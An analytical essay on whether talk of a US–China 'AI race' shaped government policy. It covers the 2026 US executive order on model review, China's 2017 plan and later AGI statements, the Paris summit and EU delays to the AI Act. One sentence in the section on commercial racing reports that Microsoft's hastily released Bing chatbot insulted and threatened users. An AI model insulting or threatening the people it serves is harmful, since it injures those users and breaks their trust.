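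Companies with their own models to release may also have influenced him. The *Washington Post* reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had called Trump too. Axios reported that both spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but Musk and Meta said he had already decided when they spoke. According to Semafor, the lobbying succeeded because it appealed to people who already favoured faster development, including officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. The race argument probably gave Trump a respectable reason to do what he was inclined to do.

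The argument seems to have had a limited effect, because on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump quietly signed a similar order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from the May draft. The government would get up to 30 days of access instead of 90, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

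At most, the race argument delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the maximum review by sixty days. The shorter review matters if a model needs more than a month of testing, but the government still ended up with more oversight than it had in April. It had also been willing to slow an American company. Kahn notes press reports that the White House, on national security grounds, had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

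Congress moved more slowly. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development. By the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only measure lawmakers could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

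Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers a general theory of such decisions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than early oversight could by reducing risk. A government that believes this will try to win first and regulate later. If its rivals reason the same way, each removes its safeguards in response to the others, and all become less safe.

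Abiri disputes all three assumptions behind the belief, including the assumption that a temporary lead will last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much computing capacity for AI. He concludes that a country would accept permanent risks for an advantage of a few months.

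Another assumption is that regulation slows companies down enough to matter. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and this cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. The median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, even as approvals increased. The last assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks unregulated development would soon improve the tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control.

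Abiri's strongest argument is the one against a lasting lead, though users' preferences between chatbots are a poor guide to military power. A lead of a few months could also matter enormously if AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes. The evidence on regulation is less convincing. The drug figures show that regulators work faster with fixed deadlines and enough money, but not that a review is faster than no review. Abiri acknowledges that bad regulation can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

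In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the Cold War, when American engineers developed formal standards for nuclear technology during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for 0.1. Engineers could set such limits at the height of the Cold War, so rivalry alone doesn't force a country to abandon them.

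Abiri is less persuasive about what governments do. He writes that linking AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", but ninety-nine senators and the governors of California and New York resisted that argument, and Trump signed the June order. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report by a European research centre with support from Amazon and Microsoft, finds that federal policy has changed mainly in the name of winning the race, while several states have passed laws closer to Biden's approach. Governors may find it easier to set aside competition with China because they don't conduct foreign policy.

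He could reply that these measures are too weak to count as "meaningful". SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, and the June order is voluntary. The objection has some force, but companies also weaken laws in industries that have no Chinese rival. Blaming race talk for weak AI laws would require evidence that they are weaker than ordinary lobbying would have made them.

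### Racing without China

AI companies had plenty of reasons to hurry apart from China. In February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a rival chatbot, and a day later Microsoft put one into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Within about ten days the Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of their conversations. Scharre had predicted that competitors would release unreliable systems for fear of being late, and two American companies were now doing so.

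Private investment in American AI reached $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Forecasters expected AI spending to reach as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites these figures to explain why the companies might not slow down even though their leaders had just asked for a slowdown. Technology shares fell after the leaders' request.

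Martin calls the companies' position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. But companies that would slow down if they could trust each other are in a stag hunt, where talk of a race can do harm, although the talk that matters most to Anthropic is about what OpenAI will do.

Commercial competition therefore explains the speed of American AI development at least as well as the contest with China does, and it also explains why companies wanted fewer rules. Without citing China, they could still have warned about holding back innovation, as Newsom did in his veto. A partisan promise is enough to explain the repeal of Biden's order. Commercial interests best explain the later chip sales, though trade diplomacy also played some part.

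Commercial interests don't explain the export controls of October 2022. American companies lost a large market because of them, and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger ones. Only a belief about China can explain why a government would accept that loss. The belief did not have to be about a race to AGI, and it may have been largely correct, since the Chinese army was trying to use AI.

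The May 2026 postponement fits both the commercial explanation and the one based on race rhetoric. Companies and their allies had commercial reasons to object, and appealing to the race was a good way to put the objection to a president who disliked regulation and was proud of leading China. The two explanations are largely compatible in such cases. Companies would have raced anyway, but whether the government restrained them depended partly on whether officials thought restraint would help Beijing. The race argument had failed in the Senate a year earlier, when its proponents had to persuade a hundred senators rather than one president.

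## What China said and did

American decisions can meet only the second of the test's three conditions, that proclaiming a race changed what governments did. The first depends partly on whether China was already racing when Western officials and writers proclaimed a race. The third depends on whether China later sped up because of what Americans said or did.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin's lesson. One of the plan's purposes, according to the opening paragraph in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), was "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. The drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition." They wrote that the major developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and they wanted China to do the same.

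China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Other translators wrote "premier" instead of "primary". Because Chinese has no articles and the adjective (*zhuyao*) can mean "major" as well as "main", the 2030 goal can also be read as becoming a major centre, which several countries could be at once.

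This is competitive language even on the milder reading. In *AGI* (2019), a talk on racing and cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh put the line about first-mover advantage directly below Putin's remark about ruling the world.

Most of the drafters' reasons were domestic, though. They wanted AI to revive economic growth, upgrade industry, and help with an ageing population and a damaged environment. They also wanted it to help keep order, partly by detecting changes in "group cognition" early. In their account of the international situation, they named no rival and admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in theory and core algorithms. They promised AI laws, ethical norms and a safety assessment system by 2025, and favoured open-source sharing.

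The people who translated the plan disagreed about what it meant. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University wrote that it was "not a moonshot" because it lacked the Moon landing's single clear objective. He compared it to a child's list for Santa, with some phrases included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination, because Chinese officials were mainly worried about problems such as health costs and city transport. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster attributed the plan partly to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant.

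Elsa Kania, who also worked on the translation, gave more weight to rivalry. She wrote that China's leaders saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition, that the army meant to use AI in command decisions and equipment, and that China might surpass the United States. Her reading is compatible with Creemers's, since a bureaucratic wish list can include overtaking a rival. But none of the plan's goals is one that only a single country can reach.

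### What prompted the plan

Kania told the *New York Times* that US policies released in 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's plan. Its article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (2018), found the plan remarkably similar to reports the Obama White House had published at the end of 2016. Both governments wanted more long-term research money, more AI researchers, and companies that shared their data. Axios (2017) made the same connection when the plan came out, pointing to a 58-page American white paper from nine months earlier.

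If Kania was right, Beijing was responding to an American policy rather than to talk of a race. Obama's officials had written about research and the economy. But they had also counted Chinese papers and reported that by 2013 China was publishing more than the United States on deep learning, so each government was already comparing itself with the other.

The American reports also can't have started Chinese planning, because Beijing issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, months before they appeared (translated by CSET as the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). It grew out of a 2015 campaign to spread the internet through Chinese industry. In March 2017 the premier mentioned AI in his annual report for the first time, and the science minister, Wan Gang, announced that a national plan was coming. A Wilson Center brief (2017), written before that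 plan appeared, gave rising labour costs and slowing growth as reasons for China's interest. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

A more dramatic explanation for China's national AI plan is AlphaGo's success at the board game Go. In an excerpt from his book, Lee calls AlphaGo's May 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment". That match came two months after Wan had promised the plan, so it may have raised the plan's profile but can't have prompted it. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 fits the dates much better. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) reports that within several months the Chinese military's joint operations command centre had argued in a publication that the victory showed AI's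 "enormous potential" in combat command.

Whether the first condition holds therefore depends on the contest. By the summer of 2017, before Putin and Schmidt spoke, China already intended to compete in the economic and military uses of AI. Anyone who said so that autumn was right, even if they exaggerated. A race to AGI might be winner-take-all, but these documents don't show China trying to get there before the United States.

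Transformer dates US fears of losing an AI race to the release of the Chinese plan, and cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which compared the moment to the space race. If Kania was right about the plan's origins, a document partly modelled on American reports had become Americans' main evidence that China was racing. This is the kind of spiral Scharre described, but it began with each side reading the other's plans, before either government had officially adopted the language of a race.

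### Worries about an arms race, and a military programme

Gregory Allen, then at CNAS, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives. Many of them shared Western fears about an AI arms race. In July, Fu Ying, a senior legislator on foreign affairs, called for cooperation to prevent the threat from AI "preemptively". In September, an influential government think tank urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. One official worried that states would attack more readily if only machines were at risk, and others worried that AI would make misunderstandings and unintended escalation more likely. A scholar at a military think tank wanted something similar to arms control, though he admitted that AI was cheap, easy to spread and hard to monitor.

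The Chinese armed forces were nevertheless developing AI for military use. In early 2018 the defence ministry set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had more than 200 staff between them. At a forum in Beijing that October, an executive of a large state arms company predicted that autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and called the military use of AI "inevitable". Chinese manufacturers were already exporting armed drones with considerable autonomy. At the United Nations, China had supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless.

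Allen observed that "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them" is common in international relations, and he did not conclude that the officials were lying. Since China was participating, American officials who feared a Chinese military AI programme were right that one existed.

There is little sign that American talk about AI caused China's pursuit of military AI. Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the Central Military Commission, said the goal was to "narrow the gap" with the world's advanced militaries. China's military budget had tripled between 2007 and 2017, mostly before anyone outside the field was discussing AI races. American ships and aircraft gave Chinese strategists enough reason to pursue AI, which they saw as a cheap way around American strengths. They expected the United States to keep spending on aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft while China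 invested in systems that could threaten them, such as autonomous submarines.

Allen also learned on his visits that Chinese government organisations routinely translated and analysed US official and think-tank reports on AI, and cited them in their own. Chinese officials could therefore notice any change in US rhetoric.

### From Xi's 2018 speech to the five-year plan

Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in October 2018. He said China must be in "the front ranks" of AI theory, hold "the high ground" in core technologies, and ensure that those technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands".

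Xi returned to the subject of AI at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. He urged the country to "achieve self-reliance and strength" and "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to the state news agency's summary, quoted in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China* (Wong, 2025). He did not name the United States.

Official American language moved from "leadership" to "dominance" between these two speeches, while Xi's hardly changed. Both times he called for a leading position and independence from foreign suppliers, and he gave independence at least as much emphasis. Two published summaries are weak evidence, however. Biden's officials were much blunter about China in private than in their documents, and Xi's colleagues may be equally blunt about America.

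In late July 2025, days after the White House published "Winning the Race", China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for international cooperation. The contrast suited Beijing, but the plan can't have been written in reply, because governments don't draft such documents in a few days. The plan was also meant for foreign governments, so it is a poor guide to what the Chinese government wants at home.

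Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative of August 2025 as China's most comprehensive AI blueprint and reports that it never refers to AGI or superintelligence. Like the earlier internet campaign, it aims to get industries to adopt the technology, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government restated these priorities within weeks of a US plan that promised American dominance, and showed no sign of having adopted the American idea of a race.

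China was still competing in the sense used by Trump's advisers, who defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Widespread use of Chinese AI in China's economy would prevent that. But China would benefit from using AI in its factories and hospitals even if the United States had no AI industry, so the policy can be explained without rivalry.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI. In Transformer's translation, the plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious verb as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous. It more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses and need not imply a machine that matches people at most intellectual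 work.

The phrase is ambiguous, so it is easy to read too much or too little into it. An official who meant AGI in the Californian sense would use the same words. The phrase also goes slightly further than the AI+ Initiative, which had left the subject out seven months earlier.

### The dispute over AGI

The fullest case against the claim that China is racing to AGI is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He found it plausible that AI would at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objected that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he could find only one country where people described the contest in those terms. Many of those people stood to gain from the investment or lighter regulation that the story helped justify.

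Ó hÉigeartaigh feared haste at the expense of safety. He also feared that governments, and officials within the same government, would disagree about what was at stake. Some would think they were competing for permanent dominance, and others would see an ordinary contest over an important technology. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

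Much of the supporting evidence comes from China specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals", and that the AI+ Initiative continues this practical approach. Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan, said that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory carries humanity into a new era, and that he rarely sees this in China. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think that real AGI would have to act in the physical world, in which case adding more computing power to language models won't produce it.

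In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, towards efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. American companies are investing far more in AI. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan cited a forecast that big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. He also cited a report that Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, was raising its spending above a multi-year plan of $50 billion. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

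American and Chinese models are closer in capability than the two countries are in spending, as Colin Kahl pointed out in January 2026. But in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially". In another, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The programme's host, Ryan Hass, who had warned about such language in 2019, said the administration often used it to explain its drive for more energy and less regulation.

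Some evidence also supports the view that China is racing to develop advanced AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. The state has invested heavily in chips for more than a decade, and the state-owned Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics.

Articles by the retired general Jack Shanahan and by Eric Schmidt, who had once warned of Chinese AI supremacy, criticized America's fixation on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use throughout society. Analysts at CSET, who have long studied Chinese technology policy, think these critics have overcorrected. They agreed that China was ahead in putting AI to use, but replied that it had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. A country can pursue both, so China's success in using AI widely is no evidence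 that it has given up on AGI.

The critics are also inconsistent about companies. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, which compares a government with a group of firms. The US government hasn't made AGI its official goal either, as the Action Plan showed. If OpenAI's ambitions count as evidence of an American race, Alibaba's should count as evidence of a much smaller Chinese one.

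China may also be spending less because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so relying entirely on computing power wouldn't make sense for them. Chan likewise attributes their choices to "industry constraints" as well as government policy. American export controls are among those constraints. China's modest spending therefore doesn't show what Beijing would do if it could buy all the chips it wanted, and supporters of the controls can fairly say that the controls helped keep spending down.

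The best evidence about Beijing's intentions is how it has used the chips it has. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by the government to centralise computing power, which any serious state project to build AGI would need. A government short of chips and desperate to reach AGI first would have more reason to pool them than one with plenty, but China's has left them scattered among competing companies and local projects. It could change that fairly quickly and might try to conceal the change. So far, though, its conduct favours the view that the Chinese state isn't racing to AGI, but not the broader claim that the whole US–China contest is imaginary.

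### Reactions to deeds and reactions to words

Chinese officials have said fairly openly which American actions alarmed them. In 2018 Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, including chips, and the company, which had been profitable, soon neared bankruptcy. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in a speech on AI to the standing committee of China's legislature that the ban "fully demonstrates" the importance of core technologies that China controlled itself. He called the ban a disaster that must not happen again. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, had drawn the same lesson in April, saying that Americans controlled the chip market and might suddenly stop selling.

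Allen concluded that the ZTE ban and an earlier American restriction, on chips for Chinese supercomputing centres in April 2015, had strengthened the leadership's existing belief in self-reliance. China had set up its national chip fund in 2014, before either restriction, and the fund went on to invest about $20 billion. A second fund, in 2018, was reportedly more than twice as large. The increase doesn't measure the effect of the ban, because officials considered the programme successful and it might have grown anyway. But when Tan explained to senior politicians why the matter had become urgent, he cited something the United States had done.

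This passes part of the test that the American evidence often failed, because a Chinese official named a specific American act as grounds for speeding up an effort to do without American technology. But the effort was about securing supply. A country that wants its own chips so that nobody can cut it off is protecting itself against a threat it has already experienced, and would have reason to do so even if nobody spoke of a race.

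The Chinese texts discussed here contain no comparable statement about an American speech. The speeches may still have done harm, because words affect how people interpret actions. When Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible, he gave Beijing a reason to see the chip controls that followed as an attempt to hold back China as a whole, whatever Washington said about weapons. Historians can't fully separate such a speech from the policy it explained.

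The clearest evidence that words alone had an effect comes from Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the US Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant objected to the plan's opening line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

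That is the mechanism Hagendorff described, operating in China. Americans who want AI regulation have to answer the objection that China won't wait, and their Chinese counterparts apparently have to answer the same objection about the United States. But this is one remark at one meeting, reported by an American who is critical of race framing, and Chinese participants at such events have an obvious interest in blaming Washington. The remark is also about the tone of a debate, not about a specific rule that Beijing relaxed or a programme that it enlarged.

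China has become more guarded in at least one respect. According to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines*, the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States because they feared that Americans might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. Hass and Balin had predicted in 2019 that each government would tighten its hold on its innovators and disclose less. The stated reason for the travel advice was again something American officials might do, but hostility between the two countries, to which race talk contributes, presumably made the threat easier to believe.

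Even the restrictions do not seem to have pushed Beijing into a race for AGI. They gave it a stronger reason to make its own chips and led Chinese companies to look for ways to do more with less computing power. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that American concerns about China are real, but warns that a strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial could do far more harm than the threat it is meant to counter. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that the restrictions have changed China's conduct more than the talk of acceleration has.

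### Whether race talk could still draw China in

China isn't clearly racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They write, "Only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative", and fear that this narrative will "goad Beijing into a contest" that China has so far declined to enter.

The fear that rhetoric could cause a race is sound in theory. In the two-state example, a state raced if it thought its rival was likely enough to race or that losing would be bad enough. American statements could persuade Beijing of both. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins is telling Beijing that the United States intends to race and that second place is worthless.

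Rendall and colleagues cite no Chinese statement or decision to show that this is happening, and some of their own observations suggest why it might not be. They infer from Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing. Beijing can draw the same inference. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, and officials who dismiss it won't race to build it, however often Americans mention it.

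Race talk is one of the things that could end their disbelief. Chinese analysts who read American documents will have seen a US commission call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and they might reasonably conclude that the Americans know something about AGI that China doesn't.

Like Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that China is not yet fully committed to an AI race but could become so. He expects AI's progress to be the cause, while they fear that American rhetoric will be. As AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, his explanation becomes more likely to be right, but also harder to tell apart from theirs, because the rhetoric is growing at the same time.

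If Beijing does begin to pool its chips and direct its companies towards AGI, the reasons its officials give one another will be the best evidence of the cause. If American rhetoric provoked the race, they should cite the Action Plan or a president's remarks, as they cited the ZTE ban after 2018. If the race began because Chinese engineers had seen what the newest models could do, officials would more probably cite the models, as the military did after AlphaGo.

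## What allied governments said and did

America's allies are a useful check on the warning because most of them, unlike China, have little hope of overtaking the United States in AI. If a government in London, Brussels or Tokyo starts to describe AI as a race it must win, and then weakens its safeguards, the language is probably part of the reason.

### Bletchley and Paris

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the European Union. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), did not mention racing or winning. It warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It said that many of the risks were international by nature, so countries could best deal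 with them together, and it promised work on a shared scientific understanding of those risks.

The declaration committed its supporters to little, since it left each country free to choose its own policies and recommended that regulation be "pro-innovation and proportionate". Still, six years after Putin's lesson, all these governments were willing to describe advanced AI as a common danger rather than a prize.

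After a second summit in Seoul, a third met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 under a new name, the AI Action Summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025), who had been vice president for three weeks, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a much-needed move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

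Vance offered the United States as the "partner of choice" for countries that wanted to use AI. Without naming China, he warned that accepting cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Trump's advisers cared most about this contest over whose technology the world uses, in which the allies were customers.

He also made a demand unrelated to China. He said some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He complained about the EU's rules on online content and data privacy, and suspected that big companies asked for safety regulation to keep out smaller ones. A European government that relaxed its rules after this speech might have done so to avoid a quarrel with Washington rather than because it had come to believe in a race,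 so the change alone would not show that race framing had an effect.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke the same day about Europe's place in "the global race for AI". In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she rejected the idea that Europe had started too late, arguing that "the AI race is far from over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She was answering people who thought that the United States and China had already left Europe behind. She never mentioned Vance, though her remarks sound like a reply to him.

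Von der Leyen adopted the word "race" but changed what it was about. She wanted Europe to concentrate on bringing AI into its industries and stop trying to copy what others did well. She praised open-source software and international cooperation, and compared the planned "gigafactories", huge computing centres for training AI models, to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share a particle accelerator. She also defended the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, arguing that safety is in businesses' interest, but promised to cut red tape.

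Bortoletto (2025), writing for the news site Eunews, thought that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". That fairly describes the mood and the funding. Von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, three-quarters of which companies and investors had already pledged. The plan included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). But she did not name an enemy, and her plan did not depend on anyone else failing.

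### The statement that two countries wouldn't sign

The summit ended with a joint statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed it, including China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia. The United States and Britain did not. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, reports that several other countries that had taken part in the Bletchley process also refused.

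The American government gave no reasons for its refusal, the Law Gazette noted. RUSI reported wide speculation that it objected partly to the language on diversity and inclusion, which conflicted with the new administration's priorities. If so, the refusal had more to do with American domestic politics than with China.

The British government did explain its refusal to sign, though not very convincingly. It said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The complaint about security is also a little odd. A note at the head of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive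 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", one of which Britain had hosted.

Britain may have been following Washington. The day before, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. But Downing Street insisted that "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on cybersecurity and on sustainability, as the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) pointed out in a letter that July. This supports the denial, because a government that was simply copying American objections would probably have avoided the sustainability agreement.

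Whatever its real motive, Britain objected that the text didn't adequately cover one kind of danger. That isn't what critics of race framing had predicted, and refusing to sign a general statement is at most a weak form of racing.

### Britain: growth first

Britain had changed its emphasis before Vance spoke. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January, a week before Trump's second inauguration. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it. The government accepted 48 of his 50 recommendations in full and the other two in part, as the law firm Edwin Coe's *The UK sets out its Action Plan for AI* recorded.

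In his foreword, Kyle wrote that Britain "risks falling behind" the advances in the United States and China. Clifford warned that Britain would have to "run to stand still", and wanted it to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He recommended expanding the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030, creating special zones where developers could build data centres quickly, and developing national champions.

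This is the language of a race, but the contest it describes isn't zero-sum. The United States, one of the two leading countries, is Britain's closest ally. Clifford listed the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, among Britain's strengths, which a country trying to beat the United States would be unlikely to do. He mainly wanted economic growth and some say in how the technology developed.

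Clifford's reasoning does resemble the reasoning behind a race in one respect. He judged that investing and preparing too little was much riskier than doing too much. Depositors in Merton's bank faced a similarly lopsided choice, and such a choice can make a government hurry even if it has no enemy in mind. But if Britain overinvests in data centres, it mostly loses money, and Scharre was worried about a different danger.

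Clifford also counted the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up at the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models, as a national asset. On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The timing suggests that Britain was following Vance's lead, but the institute kept most of its earlier work. Kyle said that this work would not change, and in July of that year the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which counts as safety work even under a narrow definition. It did drop bias, along with the broader idea of safety that had included it. The critics of 2017 to 2019 had mainly feared untested and unreliable systems, and the institute continued to work on those problems.

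Legislation is a better example of safety being given less priority. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. A year after winning, it had still not introduced a bill. Twycross wrote in July 2025 that the government was "clear in our ambition" to legislate, but also that the law had to encourage innovation, keep the burden on business low and fit into a broader global approach. That global approach may take a long time to develop while the United States is removing rules. The delay could be the race to the bottom that the critics expected or ordinary concern about investment, and it isn't clear from Twycross's letter which.

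### The European Union: independence and delay

In April 2025 the European Commission followed von der Leyen's speech with its AI Continent Action Plan. The plan covered computing centres, data, skills, wider use of AI in industry and help for companies to comply with the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, repeated that the race was far from over and said that AI would make Europe more competitive, secure and technologically sovereign.

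Sovereignty here means depending less on foreign suppliers, and most of Europe's suppliers of advanced AI are American. In September, in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2025* (2025), von der Leyen described a world in which major powers were "either ambivalent or openly hostile to Europe" and dependencies were "ruthlessly weaponised". She was talking about Europe's general position, not AI specifically. But a government that thinks this way won't simply join the American side of a contest with China, as Vance perhaps wanted, because it worries about both countries.

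Europe came closest to the prediction that governments would cut regulation when the European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act in November 2025. The act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The proposal covered the rules for high-risk uses, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. Those rules were due in August 2026. Under the proposal, the Commission could postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments to become law.

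The delay does not fit the scholars' warning well, for two reasons. First, the postponed rules mostly concern people's rights and the safety of particular products. The Commission did not propose to suspend the act's obligations for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and include the duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful ones. Second, the Commission's reasons were largely practical and commercial. Companies did not yet have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and large European firms had asked for a pause.

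Race talk may still have helped the proposal by making caution look like a disadvantage. But Europe was worried about its competitiveness before Vance's speech. CERRE attributes the shift in the positions of Europe, the United States and China in early 2025 to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, Trump's return and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published his report in September 2024, when Biden was still president.

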